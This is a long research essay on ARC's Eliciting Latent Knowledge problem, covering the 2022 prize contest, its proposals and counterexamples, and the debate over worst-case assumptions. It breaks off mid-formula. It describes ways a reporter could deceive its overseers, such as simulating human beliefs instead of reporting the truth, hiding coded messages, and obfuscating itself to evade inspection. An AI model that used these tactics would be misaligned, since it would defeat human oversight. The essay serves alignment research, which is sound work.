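1. To read a fact from a predictor, someone has to choose an interpretation, meaning a function from the activations to a human concept.
2. If one neuron holds the fact, there are few candidates. People can find the neuron by hand, and training can find it with a penalty for using many neurons.
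3. If the fact is a complicated function of the activations, the search has to include functions complicated enough to produce the fact by themselves. A reporter can then invent the structure that researchers are looking for.
4. Researchers therefore need some way to choose between interpretations. They could check whether their readings of different parts of the network agree, and judge which reading is least likely to have built the concept from scratch.
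5. Anyone who could define those checks completely could use them as a training loss for a reporter, or as a recipe for automated interpretability. Either would be a plausible solution to ELK.
6. If nobody can define them, nobody knows whether a set of ad hoc methods will keep working on more powerful models.

Interpretability therefore does not avoid the problem of ELK. Interpretability and fine-tuning both find a simple representation easily, but when the representation is complicated, the interpreter has the same problem as the builder. Christiano and colleagues thought the more important difference was in method. Interpretability researchers study how current networks store knowledge and try to extend their understanding as networks improve, while ARC wanted a strategy that would work however the predictor stored its knowledge.

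### Does it count against readable representations?

This argument shows that a plan to read the diamond's location depends heavily on the predictor storing that location in a simple way. It considers simple and complicated storage only as hypotheticals and doesn't establish which one occurs in real predictors, so evidence that storage is simple has to come from elsewhere.

Simple storage would still leave some ambiguity, because there might also be a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues suggested that people might rule it out by looking at its relationships to other neurons. This is a small version of the choice between interpretations, with a handful of candidates instead of an astronomical number.

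Sutter and colleagues have since proved that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm, a formal counterpart to the claim that a complicated reporter can invent structure. The proof shows only that such a map exists. The map would need perfect information about the network, and it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. But their experiments suggest that learning one can be easy. One language model took about 3,000 training steps to become proficient at identifying the indirect object of a sentence, yet an eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task at every stage, including before training. The method also matched the algorithm to two smaller models that never learned the task.

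The same experiments suggest a check that researchers could use without a complete definition. As training went on, simpler maps began to match the larger model perfectly, and linear maps came close only once that model was fully trained. A researcher could therefore compare the simplest map that works on a trained network with the simplest that works on an untrained copy. ARC objects that partial checks like this one might fail on more powerful models, which is a good reason for doubt but doesn't show that they will fail.

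Choosing between interpretations is a problem even for small networks, not only for huge, alien predictors. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of small trained networks, found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. It also found that one algorithm could fit in several places in the same network. The competing explanations had all met strict causal criteria, so requiring closer agreement with the network's behaviour would not have singled one out.

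Some evidence suggests that language models store variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a variable it uses in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. One reason to expect linear storage is that the rest of the network has to read the variable too, and a weighted sum is easy to compute. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss anything else, so the lack of examples is modest evidence.

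Even a complete set of checks might not solve ELK. In a discussion after ARC's 2022 contest, an ARC researcher said that the group would more or less consider ELK solved if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator. A precise enough description of how the person did it could become a regularizer. A commenter replied that using a test during training risks teaching the reporter to pass it without being honest, while using it only afterwards avoids this. A check might therefore be good enough for choosing between finished reporters but fail as a training loss. But if the check is held back, training might never produce an honest reporter to choose.

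### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders at the start of 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money even for strategies that didn't solve ELK. A strategy earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample so far, and up to $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either seemed especially promising or took a new idea to break.

The rules listed nine features of a difficult world. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. One feature is that the predictor can be arbitrarily large and each human variable depends on a constant fraction of it, which is close to the opposite of a readable representation. If that fraction were 1%, a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables would spread the diamond's location over $10^{11}$ of them.

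The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not say that real predictors look like this. Its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which deals mostly with extra sensors, claims only that the failures are possible. It says that estimating their probability would be interesting but is "definitely not what I'm doing here."

The most direct response would be to make the predictor readable. A participant in the contest's discussion suggested scoring a predictor more highly when people found it easier to make sense of its neurons. The report's authors had two replies:

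- A readable predictor might predict less well, which would break ARC's rule that a solution has to be competitive.
- The result depends on what the score measures. If it rewards interesting neurons, training will produce neurons designed to look interesting, and nobody had a good definition of neurons that are both readable and properly connected to the computation.

To answer the first reply, a builder would need to argue that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs as well. Penalties on the reporter are much easier to accept. ARC hoped that training the reporter might take about 10% of the resources needed to train the predictor, so doubling that would bring it only to 20%. Entrants therefore had a strong reason to leave the predictor unchanged and work with whatever activations it had.

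By the contest's first deadline, 25 people had sent the Alignment Research Center (ARC) 30 distinct proposals, and ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes for eight of them. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

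A prize meant that ARC had needed a further counterexample, so the list of winners is a guide to where it had to make new pessimistic assumptions. The guide is rough because ARC, by its own admission, made fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards. Afterwards, one ARC researcher put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps a third. In this researcher's view, nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed anything like a core obstruction.

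### Nearby activations, similar worlds

Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, and the screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. On the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames. The tenth attempt differs very little from the ninth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone on each of the first nine attempts, then answers that it is safe on the tenth.

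A builder could penalise such jumps, but would need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the vault's actions are a poor one. In one of ARC's examples, an AI installs a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing a single action prevents the tampering, so covert tampering may have no visible version with nearly the same actions.

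The natural alternative is to compare activations. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the predictor's activations in two scenes, and $r(h)$ is the reporter's answer about where an object is, a simple penalty would be the average of

$$\frac{\lVert r(h_1) - r(h_2) \rVert}{\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert}$$

over pairs of scenes whose activations are close together.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence, but it can change whether the sentence describes the diamond as safe or stolen. The direct translator's answer then has to change abruptly, and a human simulator could easily be smoother.

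Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so the translator would be very steep instead of discontinuous. The counterexample still works, because the penalty measures steepness. It's less clear that real networks would store opposite claims so close together, because later layers have to respond very differently to the two sentences, which is easier if their activations are far apart. A builder could reasonably hope that training separates them, but has no guarantee.

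The builder might instead train the predictor to learn a smoother representation, such as one that changes gradually over time. ARC wasn't sure that such a representation always exists. Even if it does, the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can decide where the ball ends up a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity under which the direct translator was reliably smoother than the simulator.

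### Facts with no fixed address

Six people won prizes for proposing limits on which activations a reporter can use. Like ARC's penalty on late variables, these limits were meant to exclude only the simulator, which needs the predicted video. Some entrants wanted to penalise a reporter for the number of activations it reads, and others wanted to penalise it if a second model could reconstruct the video from those activations.

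If the reporter can choose which activations to read for each input, the competent robber example from ARC's discussion of its own penalties becomes a problem again, because it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true.

The builder can prevent this by fixing a small set of activations for each question in advance. In the Game of Life, the question "is there a glider here?" concerns one neighbourhood of cells at one time. But a predictor might keep a growing list of claims in an internal language. Where it stores the claim about the diamond could depend on which other facts it added first, or be essentially random. A reporter limited to a fixed set of activations could not then answer most questions.

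This counterexample also defeats an ordinary linear probe, which applies the same weights to the same activations every time, but it doesn't defeat every readable representation. If people could decode the internal language, a short program could search the list for claims about the diamond, much as the program in ARC's easy case loops over positions in space. But the program would have to choose which activations to read for each input, so training it with a penalty on the number it reads would bring back the problem of the competent robber.

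Counting activations is a poor measure of readability. The "mine" and "yours" directions in OthelloGPT are easy to read, even though reading them can take a weighted sum of all 512 activations in a layer. A penalty on the number of activations used favours facts stored in single neurons over facts represented by directions.

Another option is random dropout, which gives each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets contain what the translator needs but not what the simulator needs. ARC replied that this could fail if the simulator needs far fewer activations. In an invented example, the two need entirely different activations, and the builder chooses the dropout rate so that 1% of subsets contain everything the translator needs. If the simulator needs far fewer activations, most of those subsets could also contain everything it needs.

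| Invented example | Share of activations kept | Chance that a subset fit for the translator also suits the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Translator needs 10, simulator needs 1,000 | 63.1% | Practically zero |
| Translator needs 1,000, simulator needs 10 | 99.5% | 95.5% |

In the second row, the translator works only if almost everything stays in, so the simulator nearly always survives too. Dropout is therefore either excellent or nearly useless, depending on how the predictor spreads out its knowledge. ARC's breaker could choose the unfavourable case, but a builder who knew that real predictors resembled the first row would have a strong reply.

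### Throwing away what viewers would see

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known as "P", won prizes for proposing to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A second model would produce a summary $Z$ that contains enough information to answer a large set of questions $S$ but not enough to reconstruct the video. Without the video, it should be harder for the reporter to work out what a viewer would believe.

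ARC replied that the compressor could itself be dishonest. It could simulate a person watching the video, work out how likely that person would think each combination of answers to $S$, and store one combination in the most efficient code. This summary repeats all the human's mistakes and reveals nothing about the video beyond those answers. It's also shorter than any summary that would help the translator, because it discards everything that means nothing to a human.

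The difficulty for the breaker is computation, because the simplest version of this compressor would have to go through every possible world. Even listing the possible answers is infeasible, since 100 yes-or-no questions have about $10^{30}$ combinations of answers. Approximations that need little compute exist in some settings, but ARC called relying on them a further pessimistic assumption, and conceded that compression does seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate humans in others.

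### Editing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal uses the reporter to define an experiment on the predictor:

1. A person asks the reporter about a scene, then picks a different answer to one question, such as "the diamond is gone".
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the change.
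4. The reporter answers further questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

The person now has an advantage because they chose the change and know what is supposed to be true. They could ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the video looks the same. A simulator that works only from the video will report that the diamond is still there, and the person will know this is wrong. This avoids the weakness of having a human operator label their own tricks, which required someone to carry out a real theft too clever for people to understand.

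The edit is much easier to make if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but ARC had already argued that there may be no such set. Its other counterexample is a reporter that uses one part of the predictor's state as a signal. The reporter simulates a human when the signal is normal, but if the signal has been altered, it treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human who believes the message. Changing the signal takes a much smaller edit than changing everything that a real theft would affect, so the search selects the signal, and the reporter's later answers all sound plausible. Adding noise might erase a message, but the reporter could store it in many places, and the noise might harm an honest reporter more.

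A related problem has since turned up in ordinary language models. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to tests that swap activations between inputs. It begins with an imaginary model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly and has one extra neuron, which records whether the subject is a man or a woman and affects nothing. Swapping values along a line halfway between this neuron and the direction for grammatical number can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

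In an invented example, the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" is then at (−2, −1) and "the woman" at (2, −1). If "the man" is given the value that "the woman" has along the diagonal line, both of its coordinates increase by 2 and it moves to (0, 1). The model now produces "are", although both subjects were singular and it never uses gender to choose a verb.

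In pretrained models, the researchers' search found features of this kind in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The search used only linear maps, so restricting interpretations to simple functions doesn't guarantee that a successful intervention reveals how the network works. The gender neuron does record gender correctly, and a probe that read gender from it would be accurate. But the swap can't establish that the network *uses* this information, which is one of ARC's informal criteria for saying that a model knows something. Nanda and colleagues' result on OthelloGPT is less exposed to this problem, because they first found their directions by training probes to read the board, then tested them with interventions.

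### A simulator in disguise

Several entrants wanted to inspect the reporter instead of the predictor. A human simulator must contain a model of how people think, so a second AI might be able to use the reporter's activations to predict people's behaviour. Other versions would measure how much someone has to alter the reporter before it predicts people well, or look for structural similarities to a model that already does. Training would then penalise any reporter that was useful for predicting people.

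ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its outputs stay the same but nobody can easily work out how it produces them or reuse its parts. Cryptographers study a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC said was widely considered plausible in 2022. An AI inspecting a simulator obfuscated this strongly could learn little except by querying it. ARC thought much weaker obfuscation would defeat the entries it received.

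A disguise makes the simulator longer and slower, but if simulating a human was much simpler than translating, the disguised version may still be simpler. Removing the disguise could also take more work than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case the inspecting AI would gain nothing from having the reporter. The same counterexample defeats a stronger version of ARC's penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, in which the builder also penalises reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors.

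A penalty on recognisable simulators rewards unrecognisable ones, which gives gradient descent a reason to disguise them that it would not otherwise have. The contest rules described this as a general strategy for the breaker, who can suppose that the model learns to minimise exactly the loss the builder trains on. ARC gave this group of entries honorable mentions but no prizes. Obfuscation came up again in ARC's own later plans.

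### The assumptions that earned prizes

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, the other AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Honest answers seem to carry information in an unusually simple and useful form, so honesty might be the reporter's best way to help. Rewarding answers merely for varying with the predictor's state wouldn't work, because a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

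A dishonest reporter could send the other AI hidden messages by varying its wording, or by answering arbitrarily whenever people are unsure of the truth. ARC thought that such channels were essentially always available, so it did not count their existence as a substantive extra assumption and gave only honorable mentions to entries that failed against them.

Better entries removed the variation in wording and required the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter would then have to encode its message in which believable world it described, for instance in what it said was happening on the far side of the moon. A builder can avoid questions unrelated to the vault, but when tampering is possible, the video will always leave some relevant facts open. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could encode messages this way with a manageable amount of computation. It called assuming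 so "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and awarded prizes to the entries that forced ARC to make that assumption.

Another group of winners relied on representations changing gradually. They would train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and adapt the reporter at each stage. The first predictor might be simple enough for honest translation to be the easiest option, and after that, slightly updating the honest reporter should be easier than switching to simulation. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small changes.

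The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modeling the world. In the Game of Life, one model might track cells and another might track gliders, with no obvious intermediate between them. A predictor could begin to average the two, giving the new model very little weight at first. Its predictions would change smoothly, but the translator would suddenly need a separate translation for the new model. Adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler than learning to translate it. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and dishonest about the rest, depending on how the predictor represents it.

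## The dispute over assuming structure (2021–2023)

ARC rejected the contest entries because it could describe a predictor that would defeat each of them. Several researchers questioned how much this proves, since people can describe many predictors that nobody will ever train. Some objected to the standard itself, while others accepted the problem but argued that real networks have structure a builder can rely on.

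### When a failure story counts as plausible

In 2021, Rohin Shah asked Christiano how compelling a failure story had to be, with a particular case in mind. People (probably including Christiano) had said early on that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later worry about inaccessible information was mostly a clearer version of that objection, and asked what had changed.

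Christiano doubted there was ever a time when nobody could tell a story about how iterated amplification would fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He also saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. The low bar is therefore less drastic than it sounds, since a builder who loses a round can't call the strategy finished but can keep working on it.

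Daniel Kokotajlo asked where the bar should go, and described five attitudes a researcher could take:

- Naive: there is a story about how the scheme works.
- Typical-case: after a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
- Worst-case: after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure.
- Ordinary paranoia: nobody can think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
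- Security mindset: there is also a written argument, from concrete and very probable premises, that the scheme won't fail.

Kokotajlo took Christiano's attitude to be worst-case, but pointed out that this depends on how strictly "plausible" is read. A loose reading makes the attitude ordinary paranoia, and a strict one makes it typical-case thinking. Christiano didn't think the line between plausible and implausible failures had to be firm. He was happy for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd, at which point researchers could try to argue that no failure story exists.

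This is a sensible way to decide what to work on next. It is less helpful for learning about real networks, because ARC rejects a strategy whether the case in which it fails is almost certain or very unlikely.

Christiano also didn't apply the standard to everything. He compared an AI that searches for ways to kill its makers to badly insecure software, where someone has made an avoidable mistake. But if asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" His optimism therefore relied on a judgement about this particular failure. It's not obvious that the judgement extends to ELK, because translating whatever an AI happens to know sounds more like designing the bridge than avoiding a mistake.

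### Every possible predictor, or every predictor that training finds

Much of the dispute comes down to which predictors a strategy has to handle. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all predictors that forecast well within the resource limits, and let $T$ be the probability distribution over the predictors that a training run would actually produce. Write $W(S, \theta)$ for "strategy $S$ yields an honest reporter for predictor $\theta$". A critic and a defender of ARC could have any of these demands in mind:

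$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{every possible predictor:} &\quad W(S,\theta) \text{ for all } \theta \in \Theta \\
\text{every trainable predictor:} &\quad W(S,\theta) \text{ for all } \theta \text{ that } T \text{ can produce} \\
\text{nearly every trained predictor:} &\quad \Pr_{\theta \sim T}\big[W(S,\theta)\big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

A strategy fails under the first demand if someone can describe a predictor that defeats it. The second demand also requires that gradient descent be able to reach that predictor, and the third that it do so often enough to matter. For example, if training always produced a variable that people could recognise as the diamond, ARC's counterexample to imitative generalization would count only under the first demand.

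ARC's rule was closest to the second demand, with the breaker getting the benefit of the doubt. Christiano and colleagues excluded silly cases such as the "banana" reporter, so a counterexample had to be more than merely possible, but they allowed any predictor that nobody could rule out as a product of training. The rule would therefore allow fewer counterexamples as people learned more about training. The builder could use a well-supported representation hypothesis to argue that a test case is implausible.

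The third demand requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which could mean two different things. Suppose someone puts the chance of an unreadable predictor at 5%. If this is an independent risk in each training run, a company that trains 30 predictors has a 79% chance of getting at least one unreadable one. But 5% might instead be the person's credence that predictors of this type never store the relevant facts readably. In that case, there is a 5% chance that all the company's predictors are unreadable, however many it trains. Testing many networks is a good way to measure the risk per run, but it provides much less information about the risk to the whole type if the networks that matter are more capable than any available for testing.

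In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, drew a related distinction between a misaligned AI and the process that trains it. A misaligned AI will look for a way through its training, so blocking only some of the ways achieves little. Gradient descent, by contrast, "isn't trying to kill you", so if rare models could pass training and then cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on how common they are.

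This gives the critics a good argument about representations, because ordinary training doesn't select for predictors that are hard to read. The argument is weaker for plans. If the vault's owners use the reporter's answers to score plans, the search will favour plans on which the reporter is wrong. If the reporter wrongly approves one plan in a million, someone choosing at random would almost never pick one of those plans, but a search through 100 million plans would find about 100 of them and could choose one if its video looked good enough. A builder might therefore accept a method that works on nearly every trained predictor, but still need the reporter to answer correctly on the worst plan.

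Another critic questioned whether honest reporting needs such demanding conditions. The critic suggested that developers might reward an AI for honesty, get most of the rewards right, and end up with an AI that has learned to report from its own world model, and asked what existing knowledge rules this out. A researcher more sympathetic to ARC granted that the simplest plan probably works for many current networks, but thought that nearly all the difficulty of ELK lies in keeping that plan working up to superintelligence. This researcher held that $T$ has to be the distribution for future training runs, which nobody can sample from yet.

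Even a perfect understanding of gradient descent might not be enough, because an AI could gain abilities after training, much as humanity accumulated technological knowledge in its culture rather than its genes. Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture raised a version of this worry with Christiano in December 2022. Alfour expected AI systems to start keeping information in places like notes on the internet, where tools for reading a network's weights would miss it, and feared this would happen at about the time the systems became dangerous.

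Christiano was the more optimistic of the two. He mostly didn't imagine particular qualitative differences between the AI systems of the time and ones that could kill everyone, though he thought there was a significant chance of such differences. He thought that if a safety approach requires people to understand a model's internals, they can test their ability to do so on models that aren't yet dangerous.

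### Other reasons to plan for the worst

Shlegeris thought people often mix up several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. Besides facing an adversary, or choosing from options that are mostly bad, a researcher might:

- want a solution general enough to work whatever the facts turn out to be
- aim at the scenarios where extra work makes the most difference
- want to eliminate a hundred failures that are each unlikely
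- correct for the usual optimism of people making plans.

Mary Phuong suggested a simpler division, between reasons to expect things to go badly and reasons to focus on the cases where they do.

ARC's main reason was generality, which doesn't require believing that representations will be unreadable. Shlegeris compared this reasoning to that of the inventors of public-key cryptography, who assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message even though they knew this is usually false. A scheme that is secure against an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening, but one designed for the easier case may not be secure if somebody is. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one; the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

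Someone who assumes the worst for the sake of generality can readily agree that a counterexample is far-fetched, but in Shlegeris's account they should also be able to say that nobody has yet convinced them the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. Christiano could say this in 2021, when he put the odds of a worst-case solution at about even. A proof that no such solution exists would remove this reason for assuming the worst.

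The argument about where work makes the most difference could support ARC's decision not to assume readable representations, even if they are likely. Shlegeris models the chance of success as a logistic function of progress minus difficulty. If $p$ is the current chance of success, a little more progress raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0099 when $p$ is 99%, so the same small amount of progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%.

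Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that representations are readable, and that success is 99% likely if they are and 50% likely if they aren't. Weighting the value of work in each case by the chance of that case gives $0.8 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.008$ for the readable case and $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ for the unreadable one, so work on the unreadable case is about six times as valuable. But if success with unreadable representations is only 1% likely, the value of working on that case falls to about 0.002 and the readable case is the better target. This argument for ARC's choice therefore depends on ELK being hard but not nearly hopeless in the cases ARC worried about.

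In February 2023 Steven Byrnes published a post about why he wasn't working on ELK, natural abstractions, debate or recursive reward modelling (which trains AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems). In his later *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects a large shift to a new AI paradigm and thinks using AI systems to supervise one another is unlikely to help after that. If Byrnes is right, evidence about how today's networks store concepts is a poor basis for assumptions about future ones, which supports ARC's caution. But his view would also cast doubt on several of ARC's own hopes for a builder, which involved AI assistants.

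### Would an accurate model share human concepts?

John Wentworth offered a reason to expect the dictionary between human and machine concepts to be manageable. Daniel Filan introduced him on episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as an independent researcher focused on formalizing abstraction. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the patterns people recognise as things are ones that many different learners would also find and use. Someone who could compute these patterns from a predictor's own probabilities could use them to locate "the diamond" inside it.

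The central mathematical idea concerns a large number of random variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as the frames of the vault's video. Wentworth looks for a summary $F(X)$, containing less information than the variables themselves, that makes most of them approximately independent:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid F) \approx \prod_i P(X_i \mid F).$$

The frames are correlated because they show the same diamond. Once the summary records what the diamond looks like, where it is and how the room is lit, a viewer can learn very little more from one frame about most of the others. A passing flicker in frames 192 and 193 doesn't go in the summary, because it is irrelevant to the other frames.

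As an invented example, suppose the predictor assigns a 50% chance to the diamond having a tiny flaw, and each frame independently has a 99% chance of showing correctly whether the flaw is there. If one frame shows the flaw, another will show it with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2$, or about 98%. Now suppose the predictor predicts that someone will put a screen in front of the camera, showing a fake with an independent 50% chance of a flaw. Seeing a flaw before the screen goes up then leaves the chance of seeing one afterward at 50%. The missing correlation indicates that the "diamond" in the later frames is a different object.

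Wentworth claimed this only for a fake that isn't a perfect simulation. If a robber taped up a sharp photograph of the real diamond, the photograph would also show the flaw, so this particular correlation would still hold after the theft.

Wentworth also saw a difficulty that ARC's criteria for knowledge set aside. An efficient predictor might not compute what happens behind the screen, because the screen alone determines the video. The predictor would then have no latent knowledge of the theft for a reporter to translate. But it might still have learned how objects move in general, since a diamond's position and orientation at two moments help to predict them at the next. People who could find that rule in the predictor could run it forward themselves and work out what happened behind the screen. Natural abstractions might therefore let people learn facts that the predictor had never computed,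 which ELK did not aim to do.

In 2022 Wentworth acknowledged that much was missing. The summary takes a lot of computation, and it mixes all the abstractions together, without separating the diamond from the wall or the diamond's shape from its position. He suggested separating them by repeatedly redrawing parts of the video from the predictor's probabilities. Most information fades quickly under this process, while the natural abstractions fade slowly. Redrawing the diamond's pixels more often should make information about the diamond fade faster than the rest, which would identify it. He hadn't worked out the mathematics but hoped to do so within a few months.

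It took longer than that. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth's description of his research strategy, the first step was still to resolve confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability work and generalize. In the 2025 update, he still wanted to find out how a network represents the patterns in its data.

That last question is the one ARC cared about. Two learners could share the concept of a diamond while one encodes it in a single direction and the other spreads it across many activations in a complicated way. Critics pointed out that the theorems don't cover encoding. A related criticism is that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. One defence is that physics strongly favours one division, since nobody has reason to use a variable that blends five distant patches of space. This still leaves open how a learner represents each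 patch. An abstraction can be natural however it is represented, but a reporter's complexity penalty depends heavily on the representation.

The natural abstractions hypothesis still appealed to people who were unimpressed by the work that followed ARC's report. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath thought much of that work had reinvented existing methods, such as probes that read only a few activations and tests that swap activations between inputs. He preferred natural abstractions, partly because he found the hypothesis plausible and thought it would be extremely useful if true. To work on ELK, he would have started with a tractable case, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from AlphaFold. ARC had used AlphaFold to illustrate how many resources explanations might require, so such a project would have directly tested one of ARC's guesses.

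### Two practical ways out

A 2022 Alignment Forum post described two ways people could solve ELK in practice if it is impossible in general. Natural abstractions could keep the translation simple enough, or science could turn out to take few resources.

The main argument for natural abstractions, according to the post, is that language has human concepts built into it, so language models have a good chance of learning them. But the author had become less optimistic. With unlimited computing power, the best way to predict a room is to simulate something like every air molecule in it, so at some point human concepts must stop being the best ones. The practical question is whether human concepts are still the best over some range of capability, and whether that range includes models powerful enough to be dangerous. Even if an experiment showed concepts becoming more natural as models grow,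 the trend could reverse at a larger size.

Defenders of natural abstractions reply that no real AI will have the computing power to simulate the world at the level of quantum physics, so it will need concepts of some kind. That seems right, but those concepts may not be human ones. Christiano's world model made of atoms had also required too much computing power, so he supposed instead that the model might use concepts simpler than atoms but still alien to us.

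If science requires few resources, people and their assistants can learn whatever the predictor knows with little extra effort, contrary to what ARC's breaker had assumed. The author noted that this would remove most of the reason to work on ELK. A reporter would only save people from having to find things out themselves, much as a reward model saves developers from asking a human to rate every output. The author wasn't optimistic about any existing way of automating science, but was not confident in this view.

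### Truth as a simple and consistent feature

Collin Burns made a more direct case for assuming structure in late 2022. He and three colleagues had just shown that a method using no human labels could often recover correct answers from a language model's activations. In a companion post for alignment researchers, he accepted a problem very like ELK but rejected the worst-case approach to it. He suspected that using incidental properties of real networks would be very helpful and possibly necessary. His argument went roughly as follows:

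1. Networks learn features that help with their task. A model that reads a run of true sentences should expect more of them, so it benefits from representing whether its input is true.
2. Networks often store such features simply. Researchers had found linear structure in word representations (famously, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"), in representations of sentiment, and in image models.
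3. Truth has logical structure that few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so people can search for a feature that behaves this way without knowing any answers.

Burns knew that the search might return the wrong feature. A powerful language model would probably also represent what a human would call true, which is about as consistent as the truth. But he expected only a handful of such features, and usually imagined that picking the right one would take between one and three bits of information. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and ten are enough for 1,024. By comparison, the dictionary for large patterns in the Game of Life example took 50,000 bits.

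He also proposed a way to get the last bit. On questions that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. This test can't separate the two on a tampered vault scene, where a viewer who sees a diamond on the screen is confident and wrong. But people could identify the right feature on questions that leave humans unsure, then use it in the vault. This works only if each feature is a single direction that stays the same across all questions, which is a strong assumption about structure.

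Burns saw a harder case in a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. He suggested, as a rough sketch, that because such an AI lies deliberately, the activations used to simulate it should be better at predicting when its statements differ from the truth.

The most substantial reply in the comments was probably from Christiano, since Burns's answer refers to the commenter's "current thinking on ELK". The commenter mostly agreed with Burns, but thought that whether a method used labels was secondary. If truth is linear, the commenter argued, honest reporting is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in ARC's report, so training with labels and a penalty for complexity would find it too. For the commenter, the important question was how simply a model represents truth, compared with anything else that would produce high-scoring answers in training.

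The commenter worried most about models that never learned from human text. The truth of an English sentence helps a language model predict the next one, but a network that plays Go may have learned things no human knows and have no use for sentences. The commenter wanted to know whether methods like Burns's work on such networks. Burns had raised the same problem, using the game-playing system MuZero as an example, and replied that he was already working on this sort of test.

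ARC's predictor forecasts video from plans, so in this respect it resembles the Go network more than a chatbot. OthelloGPT is mildly encouraging because it formed a readable representation of the board without training on any human language. But its researchers already knew to look for the state of each square, and no concept on an Othello board is beyond human understanding.

Burns was about 75–80% confident that powerful language models would represent truth, even on questions beyond humans, much as current models represent features correlated with it. Most of that confidence came from a clause allowing developers to modify the model to make this true. The commenter thought there was a better than even chance that reporting the truth would be simpler than the alternatives, "at least for some time past human level", and called testing this a key priority. The commenter also thought it would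 be "kind of crazy" for every approach Burns described to fail. The commenter saw concentrating on those failures as a subtle decision about method, and thought it also made sense to put them off until they came up.

If the commenter was Christiano, then the leading defender of the worst-case standard thought the kind of structure ARC refused to assume was more likely than not to exist. He and Burns differed by perhaps 15 or 20 percentage points on how likely it was, and disagreed more about how research should treat a premise that is probably true.

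### What would earn the premise?

Christiano had modeled his practice of arguing from failure stories on early cryptography. Modern cryptographers are pessimistic about what an eavesdropper can see, but they also rely on optimistic assumptions. Almost all public-key encryption assumes that some problem is hard for computers, and nobody has proved that any of the usual candidates is hard. If cryptographers had refused every unproved assumption, they would have had very little to offer. The critics could fairly ask why ARC shouldn't assume a representation hypothesis on the same terms.

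The terms are fairly strict, however. Take the assumption that factoring is hard. Someone picks two random primes $p$ and $q$, each $k$ bits long, and publishes $N = pq$. The assumption is that for every efficient algorithm $A$,

$$\Pr\big[A(N) \in \{p, q\}\big]$$

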